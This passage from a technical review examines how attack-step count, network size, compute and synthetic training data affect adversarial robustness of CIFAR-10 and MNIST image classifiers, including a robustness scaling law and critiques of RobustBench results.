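The most direct way to test how much the solver matters is to give the training attack more or better steps and keep everything else fixed. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) did this on CIFAR-10 by comparing the network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained with seven attack steps of size 2, with one trained with two steps of size 8. The seven-step network had 47.2% accuracy under PGD-100 and the two-step network had 46.2%, with clean accuracies of 88.0% and 88.2% respectively. Each training update took eight passes for the seven-step network and three for the two-step network. The paper infers that a stronger training attack does not necessarily produce a more robust network.

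Gowal and colleagues found that adding attack steps raised robust accuracy by less each time. Going from 4 to 8 steps added 2.59 points, going from 8 to 10 added 0.75, and going from 10 to 16 added 0.51. For comparison, robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points when they trained the same baseline ten times.

Better steps can help as well. The line search that Xiong and Hsieh used in training on MNIST also raised accuracy under ordinary PGD by 1.4 points. Only the inner maximisation changed, so this is good evidence that solving it better can improve robustness.

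The effect was much larger in the YOPO experiments on MNIST, where training with PGD-40 instead of PGD-10 added almost 20 points. The allowed perturbations on MNIST are much larger than on CIFAR-10, so ten steps may have left important parts of the set unexplored. Plain FGSM's collapse also shows how much a poor attack can reduce robustness. But once the attack finds most of the damaging perturbations, improving it further adds about a point or less on CIFAR-10 and can lower clean accuracy, as in the friendly-training experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

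### Model size and compute

Gowal and colleagues' baseline, a wide residual network with 36 million weights trained on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps, had a robust accuracy of 50.8%. A network with 186 million weights reached 52.9%, and adding 500,000 images to the smaller network's training data raised its robust accuracy to 58.4%. With larger networks, averaging and a smoother activation function, they reached 57.2% without extra images and 65.9% with them. In these experiments, extra images improved robust accuracy more than any change to the attack beyond its eighth step.

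Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models. They varied the network size, loss, activation function and number of attack steps (1 to 10), whether they used averaging, and whether they added a million synthetic images. They fitted a statistical model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from these choices. Synthetic data, the loss and the number of weights were the three most important predictors, ahead of the number of attack steps. The loss and averaging mattered a good deal without synthetic data, but adding it reduced their influence and made network size matter more. The ranking has no confidence intervals, and averaging always came with 400 training epochs instead of 100, so the effects of averaging and longer training can't be separated.

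The best accuracy Debenedetti and colleagues reached at each level of compute grew roughly as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%. They also tried to reproduce an earlier result of 63.6% with the same published settings, but reached only 59.9%. This gap of almost four points is larger than most gains from stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, so small differences between papers are weak evidence about their solvers.

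### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more synthetic data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images and fitted the loss under attack with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. In their version, B and E also depend on image quality, which they measure by how closely the generated images resemble real ones as a group.

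According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at similar rates when the generator is good. With 100 times as much compute, each should grow about tenfold. The previous record network was too large for its compute budget. Training a network less than a third of its size on more images, with the same budget, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. The largest network in the study was trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

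Its training attack was still PGD with ten steps of size 2/255, as in the baseline of Gowal and colleagues. The network, data, loss, averaging and amount of training all changed between the 50.8% and 73.71% results, but the search for perturbations did not get longer. The final network was trained with TRADES, so the attack maximised a different quantity from the baseline's.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy would eventually plateau near 90% with more scaling. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model. This extrapolation covers nine orders of magnitude, so it is highly uncertain.

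The plateau may partly reflect the test, since some perturbations change what an image appears to show. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because their original labels no longer fitted. Without these images, the network's accuracy would be 79.5%. If people recognised every attacked image that the network got right, they would average 90.5% accuracy on the full set, close to the predicted plateau. This agreement only weakly supports the prediction, because there were just three human participants, all from the research team.

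### The leaderboard and synthetic images

RobustBench lists each model's architecture and use of extra data, but it does not hold either constant. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench's ℓ∞ category, published from 2018 to 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. A large residual network by Wang and colleagues was first on CIFAR-100 and fifth on CIFAR-10. The leading CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on synthetic images, which the FastAT Benchmark prohibits.

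Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking RobustBench* that synthetic training images may cause current benchmarks to overestimate robustness on new images. They found that large synthetic datasets contain images more similar to the test set than the original training images are, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic images gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. They call this an implicit information advantage.

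Close matches between generated and test images alone don't prove that the scores are inflated. Hundreds of millions of samples from a generator trained only on the training images can include close matches to test images, because the samples and the test images resemble the same kind of photograph. New photographs from the same source would have close matches too, so the test score would still be a fair estimate for them. The scores would be too high if the generator had learned from the test images.

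The 1% experiment also selected images by comparing them with the test set, which ordinary training does not do. The selected images help on this test set, but a network trained on the same small selection might do much worse on other images. Testing the networks on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes would show whether the gain from synthetic data also appears on new images.
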